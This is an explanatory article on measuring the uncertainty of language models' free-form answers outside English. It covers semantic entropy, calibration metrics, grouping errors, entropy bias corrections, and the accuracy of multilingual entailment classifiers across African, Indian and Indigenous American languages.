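# Measuring the uncertainty of language models' free-form answers in languages other than English

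## What does it mean to measure a model's uncertainty about a free-form answer?

A language model is a program that continues text. When the text is a question, the continuation serves as an answer. Wrong answers read as fluently as right ones, so uncertainty estimation tries to tell them apart by giving each answer an uncertainty score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. A confidence score runs in the opposite direction and should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. An application can use either score to decide when to withhold an answer, pass it to a person, or search for evidence before responding.

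Researchers have proposed dozens of such scores but tested most of them only in English, as Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) point out in *Shared Doubt*. Models may well be less reliable in languages with less training data, so a warning would be most useful there. Whether a score that works in English also works in Amharic or Bengali depends on what it is computed from.

### How one question gets several answers

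A model builds its answer one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a component called the tokeniser splits text into them. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with the opening "Lionel Messi is a". The training text probably mentioned Messi often, so "footballer" should get a high probability and "carpenter" a low one. After "John Smith is a", the probability may spread thinly over many professions.

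The next step is to pick a token. Always picking the most probable one gives essentially the same answer every time. Sampling instead draws a token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, while at temperature 1 it follows the model's own probabilities. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

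Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a complete answer. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.72. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because more factors are multiplied, so many methods use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead (about 0.85 here).

For multiple-choice questions, the probabilities a model gives to the options are nearly all one needs to measure its uncertainty. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models questions with lettered options and compared the probabilities of the letters. For their largest models, these probabilities closely matched how often the answers were correct. They stress that the model has to see the options first. Without them, probability is split between correct answers such as "Washington" and "George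 Washington, the first US president".

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses a numerical example to illustrate the problem. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads, is 0.94 over these three strings, and would be the same if the second string were "Rome". Adding the probabilities of the two wordings that mean Paris lowers the entropy to 0.33. The higher figure mostly reflects uncertainty about phrasing, which doesn't matter to someone who wants the answer.

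Free-form answers are also harder to mark. A program can check a multiple-choice letter against an answer key, but marking free text requires deciding whether, for example, "the city on the Seine" counts as "Paris". This decision, called the correctness label, comes from string matching, another model acting as judge, or a person.

### Three families of scores

Some uncertainty scores use the token probabilities that the model already computes when it generates an answer. The simplest is the probability of the answer, usually expressed as the average negative log probability of its tokens; perplexity is the exponential of that average. Other scores use only the least likely token, or the entropy of the distribution at each step. All of these take little compute because they need only one pass, but they require access to the probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. They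 also measure confidence in a particular string of tokens, including filler words, so a correct answer with unusual phrasing can be scored as uncertain.

Sampling consistency, the agreement among several answers to the same question, needs only the text. The idea behind SelfCheckGPT is that a model with a firm grasp of a fact will repeat it across samples, whereas invented details will vary and contradict one another. Manakul and colleagues generated one main answer at temperature 0 and 20 more at temperature 1, then checked each sentence of the main answer against all 20. They tried five ways of checking:

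- BERTScore, which measures how similar two sentences are
- automatically generated quiz questions, answered from each sample
- a simple word-count model built from the samples
- an entailment classifier, a model that decides whether one text implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another
- a prompt asking a language model whether the sample supports the sentence

In the prompt version, a "No" counts as 1 and a "Yes" as 0, so a sentence scores 0.75 if 15 of the 20 samples don't support it. On biographies written by GPT-3, the method identified false sentences better than token probabilities did. Semantic entropy also belongs to this family. It groups samples by meaning before computing the entropy.

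Probes look inside the model. At every layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts whether the answer is correct. In its plainest form it computes

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(v \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $v$ and $b$ are the weights and offset that training sets, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Kyriakou and colleagues feed their probe a weighted average over all layers, taken either at the last token of the question or at the last token of the answer. A trained probe costs almost nothing to run. Training it takes a stock of answers that already carry correctness labels, plus access to the model's internals.

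### Asking the model itself

One can also ask the model whether its answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), in which the prompt repeats the question, adds the model's own proposed answer, and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The score is the probability that the model gives to option A, rather than anything in the text of its reply. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to be near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples helped, and so did showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them.

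Verbal confidence is an even simpler measure. Researchers prompt the model to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase, and use its response as the score. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten phrases, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). This method works with any model that accepts text, but the scores are often poor. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Larger models are not necessarily reliable either. Among the 15 frontier models that ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared in *ConfidenceBench*, the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

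### Low uncertainty does not prove truth

A model that learned a misconception from its training text can repeat it in every sample. If 20 samples all name Sydney as the capital of Australia, an agreement score will show no uncertainty, even though every answer is wrong.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, aim to detect only errors that are arbitrary as well as wrong. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model may answer KRAS G12C (correct) on one run and KRAS G12D (incorrect) on the next. Sampling several answers can reveal this kind of error. They say their method "does not guarantee factuality" because it does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

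Models sometimes make confident errors even on questions they can answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected English questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then changed the prompt and collected the resulting mistakes. Depending on the setting, 9% to 43% of those mistakes came with high certainty. In principle, a probe has a better chance of detecting such errors because it learns from correctness labels rather than from disagreement between answers, but only if its training data contain similar errors.

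A model's answers can also differ from each other when all of them are correct. If you ask a model for a number between 1 and 100 that is not prime, 20 samples may give 20 different correct answers.

### Ranking and calibration

Testing an uncertainty score requires the score and a correctness label for each answer. The table shows six hypothetical answers. Confidence is 1 minus the uncertainty score, and the last column shows the same confidences compressed into the range above 0.9.

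| Answer | Label | Uncertainty | Confidence | Inflated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| B | right | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| C | wrong | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| D | right | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| E | wrong | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| F | wrong | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Three wrong and three right answers make nine pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer scores higher in eight of them, so AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. The exception is the pair of C, which is wrong, and D, which is right but scores higher. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Farquhar and colleagues averaged AUROC over 30 combinations of English tasks and models.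 They got 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.70 for P(True), and 0.69 for both ordinary entropy over token sequences and a classifier on hidden states.

Calibration is about the numbers themselves: of all answers with confidence 0.8, do 80% turn out to be right? The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

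$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is a bin and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose there are two bins, split at a confidence of 0.5. Answers A to D, in the upper bin, have an average confidence of 0.75, and three of the four are right, so the gap is zero. E and F, in the lower bin, have an average confidence of 0.20, and neither is right, so the gap is 0.20. ECE is 4/6 × 0 + 2/6 × 0.20, or about 0.07.

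That excellent-looking score depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins, each of the six answers has its own bin, and ECE is 0.30. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn about this in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* and add that papers rarely justify their choice of bins.

With the inflated confidences, the order of the six answers is the same, so AUROC is still 0.89. Average confidence is now 0.96, though only half the answers are right, so ECE with the same two bins rises to 0.46. The score still ranks the answers well, but it greatly overstates how likely they are to be right. Real scores behave this way too. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), perplexity on a small Qwen3 model had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.74 on English trivia questions.

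The opposite failure is also possible. If all six answers get a confidence of 0.5, ECE is exactly zero, but AUROC is 0.5 because the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Kyriakou and colleagues include a baseline that uses only the overall share of correct answers in the training data. On one multilingual question set, it has an ECE of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.50.

The property that matters depends on the use. Ranking is enough to choose the most doubtful tenth of answers for human review. Showing users a percentage requires calibration, as does using a fixed cut-off that must mean the same thing in every language. Bad calibration is easier to fix than bad ranking, because rescaling can correct the scores without changing their order. But choosing the right rescaling requires labelled answers, which are scarce in many languages.

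### What "low-resource" means, and where language enters

The term "low-resource language" has no agreed definition. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, found that papers on language technology had applied it to 1,073 languages, with anything from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. The number of speakers is a poor guide. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), an analysis of 150 papers, cites Quechua, which has millions of speakers but still lacks the resources for high-performing systems. Where the papers based the label on data, it most often referred to a lack of labelled data.

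For work on uncertainty scores, it is useful to define a low-resource language as one with little text or labelled data for training models and tools. Most languages fit this definition. Massoud and Ahmadi scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on available resources, and 73.6% scored below 10. Only 210 appear in any of the nine test collections they counted. A language can also have plenty of one resource but little of another, so it helps to specify which resource is missing and which part of a method needs it.

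| Method | Parts that depend on the language |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | tokeniser; the model's own training text |
| Agreement among samples | entailment classifier, embedding model or judge model that compares answers; sometimes a translator |
| Probes | labelled answers for training; the model's hidden states for that language |
| P(True) and verbal confidence | wording of the prompt; the model's command of words such as "true" or "likely" |
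| Testing any of these | questions, often from a translator; correctness labels from string matching, a judge model or people |

The tokeniser affects every row because it splits words into pieces, and the number of pieces determines how many probabilities are multiplied together. An embedding model turns sentences into lists of numbers that are close together when the sentences have similar meanings. If it handles a language badly, it places paraphrases too far apart, and agreement looks lower than it is.

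Probes need no such comparison tool, but they depend on labels that match the data they are used on, and a new language changes that data. This dependence shows up even within English. Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model, with an added classifier, to predict which questions it could answer. Trained only on trivia, it reached an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia and 0.61 on completing passages from stories. Adding labelled examples from the story task and two others raised the story AUROC to 0.85.

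A single experiment can combine these parts. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate English factual questions into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Some of the translation systems they tried turned the company name "Future Shop" into the Hindi for "shop of the future". They wrote prompts in each language to stop models from replying in English, grouped sampled answers with a multilingual embedding model, and marked an answer correct if it contained the reference string. A low AUROC for Bengali in such a set-up could mean that the model's uncertainty signal is weak in Bengali, or that one of those four steps went wrong.

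## How does semantic entropy work, and what happens when answers are grouped wrongly?

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues revised it a year later. Most of the method is simple arithmetic, but the hard part is deciding which answers mean the same thing. This step also depends most on the language.

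### From sampled answers to a score

The model first answers the same question several times, usually ten. Low temperatures give too little variety and high temperatures give too many bad answers. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, but later work mostly uses 1. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) sample at 1, then draw one more answer at 0.1, which they treat as the model's best guess and label as correct or incorrect.

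Next, an entailment classifier compares pairs of answers in both directions, and two answers count as equivalent only if each implies the other. If the question is where the Louvre is, "in Paris" implies "in France" but not the reverse, so the two answers are not equivalent. The program puts the question in front of both answers because "Paris" on its own is not a claim and can't imply anything. The original classifier was DeBERTa-large, trained on MNLI, a collection of English sentence pairs. Kuhn and colleagues checked it against 300 hand-labelled samples from each of two English question sets, and it was right about 93% of the time on one and 95% on the other.

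The program then builds groups one answer at a time. It compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group. If the two imply each other, the new answer joins that group, and if it matches no group, it starts its own. Grouping ten answers takes 9 comparisons if they all match and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison is run in both directions.

This shortcut can make the grouping depend on the order of the answers, because a classifier's equivalence judgments aren't always transitive. Suppose it matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If B comes first, all three are grouped together, but if A comes first, C ends up alone. Kuhn and colleagues noticed no practical problem from this in English, where most cases were clear. It could matter more with a weaker classifier, which might fail to match any later paraphrase with an oddly phrased first answer.

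The last two steps add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $s$ is an answer, and $c$ is a group of answers with the same meaning. With natural logarithms, semantic entropy is in units called nats. It is 0 when all answers share a meaning.

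Ten samples cover only part of what the model might say, so the group probabilities add up to less than 1. The 2023 version averaged the negative log probabilities of the groups, giving each group equal weight. The 2024 version rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 and weights each group by its share. Farquhar and colleagues found that this works much better.

They also introduced a discrete version, which ignores token probabilities and uses only the number of answers in each group:

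$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{discrete}}(x) = -\sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{N}\,\log \frac{n_c}{N}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of answers in group $c$ and $N$ the total. It works with any model that returns text, and it seems to lose very little. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, compared both versions on five English question sets. For the two largest models they tested, the AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01.

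Simply counting the groups gives much of the same information as semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, a set of English trivia questions, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 1.9 meanings among ten sampled answers when the model's answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. The count alone predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. The gap was wider on CoQA, where the model answers from a supporting passage, at 0.66 compared with 0.77.

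### A worked example

Suppose a model is asked in which year the Berlin Wall fell. Of its ten answers, four are "1989", four are "9 November 1989" and two are "1991". For someone who wants the year, that makes one group of eight and one of two:

$$-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) = 0.50$$

The two-way test may not produce these groups. "9 November 1989" implies "1989", but not the reverse, so a strict classifier splits the eight answers into four and four:

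$$-(0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) = 1.05$$

This wrong split more than doubles the score, though the model's answers haven't changed. If the classifier makes the opposite mistake and treats all ten answers as equivalent, they form one group with a share of 1. This wrong merge gives an entropy of 0, so the score no longer reflects the disagreement about 1991.

Splitting a group raises the score by that group's share of the samples times the entropy of the split, which here is 0.8 × ln 2, or 0.55. Even if only one of the eight answers is wrongly put in a group of its own, leaving groups of seven, one and two, the score rises to 0.80.

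Both mistakes occur in English. Farquhar and colleagues show a case much like the one above, in which full dates and bare years ended up in separate groups. They also found a wrong merge, in which the method treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent, although the question was which part of the body encephalitis inflames. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) gives further examples of wrong splits. In one, both answers say that mitochondria supply cells with energy, but the two-way test fails because only one adds "in the body".

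McCabe and colleagues measured how common these errors are. They used GPT-4-turbo to generate English questions that each have several correct answers, such as naming a continent, and a person grouped GPT-4o-mini's responses by meaning. On questions where the person put every response in one group, an automatic method makes a wrong split whenever it separates two responses. A newer DeBERTa classifier separated 11% of the pairs of responses to these questions, and a prompted language model separated 20%. Wrong splits are therefore fairly common even in English, which has the best tools, and are likely to be more common in languages with less labelled data for training entailment classifiers.

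### What grouping errors do to detection

How grouping mistakes affect error detection depends on how they are distributed across questions. The table shows four hypothetical questions in one language, with ten sampled answers each. An application flags every answer whose semantic entropy is above 0.6, a cut-off that worked well in English.

| Question | Label | True groups | Correct grouping | Every group halved | Only B's large group halved | Everything merged |
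|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 10 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| B | right | 8, 2 | 0.50 | 1.19 | 1.05 | 0 |
| C | wrong | 6, 2, 2 | 0.95 | 1.64 | 0.95 | 0 |
| D | wrong | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 1.33 | 2.03 | 1.33 | 0 |
| AUROC | | | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Flagged | | | C, D | A, B, C, D | B, C, D | none |

If the classifier splits every group in half, each question's entropy rises by exactly ln 2, or about 0.69. The questions stay in the same order, so AUROC is still perfect. But the English cut-off now flags all four answers, including the two right ones. Someone who looked only at AUROC would conclude that the method works in this language, even though it rejects every answer. A new cut-off would solve the problem, but choosing one requires labelled answers.

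If the classifier splits only B's large group in half, B's score rises above C's. This puts one of the four pairs of a wrong and a right answer in the wrong order, so AUROC drops to 0.75. Changing the cut-off can't fix this. If the classifier merges all the groups, every score is 0 and AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

There is little reason to expect wrong splits to raise every question's entropy equally, which would be the mildest case. Dates and long names can be phrased in more ways than a single number, so some questions' scores will rise more than others. Entropy for ten samples also cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30. A question with ten different answers is already at that maximum, while one with ten matching answers can rise from 0 to 2.30. Wrong splits therefore mainly affect questions that the model answers consistently, which are more often the ones it gets right. Wrong merges can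 only lower scores, so they mainly affect questions with scattered answers. Both errors narrow the gap in scores between consistent and scattered answers that detection relies on.

Some experimental evidence in English suggests that poor grouping hurts detection. When Kuhn and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5 on CoQA, the accuracy of the equivalence test fell to 61% on 100 hand-checked cases. Semantic entropy then did worse than ordinary length-normalised entropy, which it had beaten at lower temperatures. Many of the answers at that temperature were nonsense, so this isn't a clean test of grouping. But the token probabilities of those answers kept some predictive value, which suggests that the grouping step failed first.

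In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) used a fixed cut-off to train a Llama 3 model to reply "I don't know the answer" to questions with higher semantic entropy. They tried nine cut-offs from 0.25 to 2.25 and kept the one that worked best on held-out questions. With a cut-off of 0.75, the model would learn to answer the Berlin Wall question if its answers were grouped correctly, but to refuse it if they were wrongly split. A cut-off carried over from English could therefore teach a model to refuse questions that it answers consistently in another language.

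### Alternatives to hard groups

Several methods try to avoid all-or-nothing decisions about meaning. Grewal and colleagues drop the entailment classifier altogether. Their score is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers, where $e_i$ is the list of numbers that an embedding model produces for answer $i$:

$$\mathrm{SEU}(x) = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. It was 0.97 for the two answers about mitochondria, so the extra words "in the body" hardly raise the score.

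On a set of English search questions, with Llama 3.1 8B and each method's best cut-off, the embedding score accepted 78% of the right answers and semantic entropy accepted 65%. The embedding score also accepted more of the wrong answers, 26% against 17%. One likely reason is that two sentences can have similar embeddings when they differ only in a name or a number, and that detail often determines whether an answer is right.

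This method needs no entailment data in the target language, but it does need an embedding model that handles the language well. Suppose that in English, paraphrases have a similarity of 0.9 and different answers have a similarity of 0.5. A question with ten matching answers then scores 0.10, and one with groups of eight and two scores 0.24. If paraphrases in another language reach only 0.7 and different answers stay at 0.5, the same questions score 0.30 and 0.37. Both scores are higher, so a cut-off chosen for English no longer fits. The gap between them also halves, from 0.14 to 0.07, so noise can more easily hide the difference.

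Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues proposed, keeps the entailment classifier but gives partial credit. For each ordered pair of answers, "entailment" counts as 1, "neutral" as 0.5 and "contradiction" as 0. Adding up the two directions gives a weight $W_{ij}$ between 0 and 2, and the answers become points in a network with links of these strengths. The rest is matrix algebra:

$$L = D - W, \qquad K = e^{-tL}, \qquad \mathrm{KLE} = -\sum_k \lambda_k \log \lambda_k$$

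$D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the total link strength of each answer. $K$ describes how heat placed on one answer would spread to the others after a time $t$. The heat would spread quickly along strong links and not at all between unconnected answers. The $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $K$ after it is rescaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. The more closely the answers are linked, the more one eigenvalue dominates and the lower the entropy. Nikitin and colleagues prove that a suitable choice of $K$ gives exactly semantic entropy, so hard groups are a special case.

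In the Berlin Wall example, "9 November 1989" implies "1989" and the reverse is neutral, so partial credit gives those two answers a link of 1.5 rather than none. With $t$ = 0.3, a default that Nikitin and colleagues consider reasonable, the score is 0.86 if the classifier recognises all eight answers as equivalent and 1.04 if it recognises the implication in only one direction. The same mistake raises semantic entropy from 0.50 to 1.05.

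In 60 combinations of English question sets and models, kernel language entropy usually beat semantic entropy. For Llama 2 70B on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.84, against 0.77 for semantic entropy. Exceptions included Falcon 40B on search questions, where it scored slightly lower (0.76 against 0.78).

Partial credit helps with borderline cases, but not when the classifier can't handle the language. If it returns "neutral" for every pair of Amharic sentences, every link has a strength of 1 and all questions get the same score. Discrete semantic entropy has the same problem, since every answer forms its own group and every question scores 2.30.

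The remaining option is to still group the answers but replace the classifier with a prompted language model. The prompt contains the question, two answers and an instruction to decide whether the first entails the second. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this, and Tjandra and colleagues tried Llama 3 70B alongside DeBERTa. A general model needs no labelled sentence pairs in the target language, and it may correctly match an acronym to the full name of the same organisation. It takes more compute, with up to 90 calls per question for ten samples.

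Farquhar and colleagues found that models can judge whether two answers match much more easily than they can answer the original question. This is encouraging for languages in which models know less, but the evidence is from English, and a model that reads a language poorly may fail at both tasks. In the English comparison by McCabe and colleagues, the prompted model was not clearly better than the DeBERTa classifier. On questions with several meanings, the prompted model agreed with the human grouping on 84% of pairs, and the classifier on 85%.

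Answers can also be grouped by whether their embeddings lie within a set distance of each other. Agreement was 82% at the smallest distance tested and 66% at the largest, so the distance is another setting that may need adjusting for each language.

### Too few samples make the score too low

Even when answers are grouped correctly, ten samples can miss some of the meanings that a model would produce if asked more often. Discrete semantic entropy gives these unseen meanings a probability of 0 and divides their share among the observed meanings, so the distribution looks more concentrated than it is. If a model has 20 equally likely meanings, the true entropy is ln 20, or 3.00, but ten samples can give at most ln 10, or 2.30.

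The classical Miller correction for this bias, which *A note on entropy estimation* (2015) discusses, adds $(M-1)/2N$ to the estimate, where $M$ is the number of categories and $N$ is the number of samples. For two meanings and ten samples, that is only 0.05. The formula assumes that every category appears many times, so it is of little use for meanings that appear once or never, and no other estimator is free of bias in general either.

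McCabe and colleagues measured the effect in five language models of up to 12 billion parameters, using four English question sets. They used semantic entropy from 100 samples as an approximation of the true value. With ten samples, the discrete version and the version with token probabilities were both too low on average, by about the same amount.

One remedy comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet caught. If many species turn up only once in a sample, there are probably more to find. The Good-Turing estimate puts the share of the population that the sample covers at $C = 1 - f_1/N$, where $f_1$ is the number of categories seen exactly once. The Chao-Shen estimator uses this to correct the entropy:

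$$\hat{H} = -\sum_{c} \frac{C\hat{p}_c \log (C\hat{p}_c)}{1 - (1 - C\hat{p}_c)^N}, \qquad \hat{p}_c = \frac{n_c}{N}$$

Multiplying by $C$ sets aside some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with that probability appears in the sample at least once, so rare meanings count for more. The formula fails when all ten answers differ in meaning, because $C$ is then 0.

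The hybrid version by McCabe and colleagues avoids this by also estimating the number of meanings from the entailment probabilities between all pairs of answers. On biomedical questions with Llama 3.1 8B, the mean squared error was 1.68 for the uncorrected score, 1.06 for Chao-Shen and 0.80 for the hybrid.

A more accurate entropy estimate does not necessarily detect errors better. When McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven methods by how well they detected wrong answers, the hybrid entropy came fourth or fifth. Chao-Shen did no better than the uncorrected score, and both ranked between seventh and eleventh. Kernel language entropy and two estimates of the number of meanings ranked highest.

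In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) propose another way to estimate the unseen share. They assume a value for it, calculate how much a new sample of the same size should then miss on average, and adjust the value until the two agree. In simulations with ten samples and more categories than samples, this method had the lowest average error for all eight families of distributions they tried. A variant of it ranked third among the methods they compared for detecting errors.

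Corrections can also reduce the number of samples needed. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) start from a prior belief about how many meanings a question's answers are likely to have and update it with each answer. They also use token probabilities. If a single answer has a probability of 0.6, its meaning must have a probability of at least 0.6. On average, their estimator needed 59% as many samples as the standard ones to reach the same AUROC. The gain was largest with very few samples. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.74 with two samples, against 0.67 for the discrete version, and 0.76 with five, against 0.73. They derived the prior from 200 questions per data set. A new language would probably need its own set of questions, with answers grouped by meaning but not labelled for correctness.

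All of these corrections assume that the answers have been grouped correctly. McCabe and colleagues point out that wrongly splitting answers with the same meaning into separate groups raises the score, so the final result may be too high even though the estimator is biased downwards. The two errors can cancel out on average while the scores for individual questions are still badly wrong.

A correction can also make the error from a wrong split worse. In the Berlin Wall example with groups of eight and two, Chao-Shen raises the score only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.54. If the classifier wrongly puts one of the eight answers in its own group, the uncorrected score rises to 0.80 and the corrected one to 1.00, because the formula uses meanings seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. In a language where the classifier often separates paraphrases, the correction may therefore cause more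 error than the bias it is meant to remove.

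## How reliable are entailment classifiers and sentence embeddings outside English?

Most entailment classifiers learn the task from English examples, even if people later use them for other languages. They do well in languages with a lot of online text and much worse in languages such as Ewe and Wolof. The tests that show this use full sentences, but the answers compared to calculate semantic entropy may be only a word or two long.

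### How a classifier learns entailment in several languages

Entailment classifiers and sentence embeddings for languages other than English usually start from a multilingual encoder, a model that turns text into lists of numbers but doesn't write answers. XLM-R, for example, learned from unlabeled web pages in 100 languages by predicting hidden tokens. All the languages share one model and one vocabulary of 250,000 word pieces, so something learned in one language can help in another.

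Researchers then add a small output layer and train the model on pairs of sentences labelled as entailment, neutral or contradiction. English has nearly a million such pairs, but few other languages have anything comparable. In zero-shot transfer, researchers train the model only on the English pairs and rely on the shared encoder to carry the skill over to other languages. In "translate-train", they train it on machine translations of the English pairs into the target language. A third option, which a later section covers, is to translate the answers into English.

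Much of the testing goes back to *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018). They collected 7,500 new English pairs from ten kinds of text, including telephone conversations and fiction, and hired translators to put them into 14 other languages, such as Swahili and Urdu. The translated pairs kept their English labels. To check these labels, bilingual annotators labelled samples in English and French without seeing the originals. They matched the official label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French, so translation seems to have done little harm, though it occasionally changed the correct label. In one Chinese pair, "upright", said of someone standing, became "sitting upright", which turned an entailment into a contradiction.

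The classifiers of 2018 were weak by today's standards. The best one with a shared encoder was 74% accurate in English, 68% in French and 56% in Swahili, compared with 33% for guessing.

### Accuracy by language

The main test for African languages is AfriXNLI, from *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024). Professional translators translated part of XNLI into 15 more languages, with 600 test pairs per language. The paper's best classifier, AfroXLMR-76L, is a version of XLM-R with extra training on text in 76 languages, 72 of them African. It learned entailment only from English pairs. The table compares it with GPT-4o, using the best of five prompts for GPT-4o, and shows how much text each language has in a large collection of web pages.

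| Language | Web text (MB) | AfroXLMR-76L (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000,000 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| French | 1,000,000 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Swahili | 2,400 | 73.3 | 71.5 |
| Hausa | 630 | 73.3 | 75.2 |
| Amharic | 509 | 78.5 | 71.8 |
| Yoruba | 239 | 63.2 | 64.5 |
| Ewe | 33 | 58.3 | 45.0 |
| Wolof | 5 | 51.8 | 52.7 |

Across all 16 African languages, the classifier averages 66% and GPT-4o averages 64%. The Lingala data is probably faulty, because every model scored about 33% on it, even AfroXLMR-76L, which had trained on Lingala text. Without Lingala, the averages are 68% and 66%.

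The standard large version of XLM-R, trained on the same English pairs but without the extra training on African text, scored 16 points lower on average. An encoder can therefore improve a lot in a language without labelled pairs in it, as long as there is enough unlabelled text.

Ready-made public classifiers tend to do worse. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, tested three on 15 African languages and found average accuracies of 41%, 52% and 55%. The best choice depended on the language. The medium-sized mDeBERTa was 22 percentage points more accurate than the larger XLM-R in Igbo but 14.5 points less accurate in Amharic. The models also list their three labels in different orders. A program that ignores this will treat "contradiction" as "entailment" and produce plausible but wrong numbers without an error message.

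Ogunade also found that the English scores of such classifiers can be misleading. Of the 1,050 English pairs in AfriXNLI, 1,047 appear word for word in XNLI, and two of the three classifiers had trained on XNLI's development pairs. The third, the larger XLM-R model, got every English test pair right, which suggests that it had trained on the test pairs too, although Ogunade could not confirm this. The French and Swahili parts have the same problem. Comparing these scores with those for Igbo or Zulu will therefore overstate the gap between languages.

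*Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation* (Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy on AfriXNLI is unstable with fewer than about 300 pairs. Even with 600 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way, so most of the differences between the two models in the table are too small to be strong evidence that either model is better.

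Scores are higher for Indian languages than for most African ones. *IndicXNLI* (2022) trained XLM-R in one of 11 languages at a time and tested it in all 11. After training in Marathi, the model scored from 65% in Telugu to 75% in Bengali and averaged 71%. Bengali was among the best languages even though many studies call it low-resource. Training in Kannada, Malayalam or Odia gave about 33% in every language, so those runs probably failed and are weak evidence about the languages themselves. The better runs still scored well below the 88% that AfroXLMR-76L reaches in English, but that is a different model.

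The lowest scores come from *AmericasNLI* (2021), which covers ten Indigenous languages of the Americas that were not in XLM-R's training data. After training on English pairs, the smaller version of XLM-R averaged 38% on these languages, barely above guessing, compared with 74% on the 15 XNLI languages. Further training on ordinary text in each language raised the average to 44%. Nearly all of this gain came from a few languages, especially Quechua, which rose from 37% to 62%.

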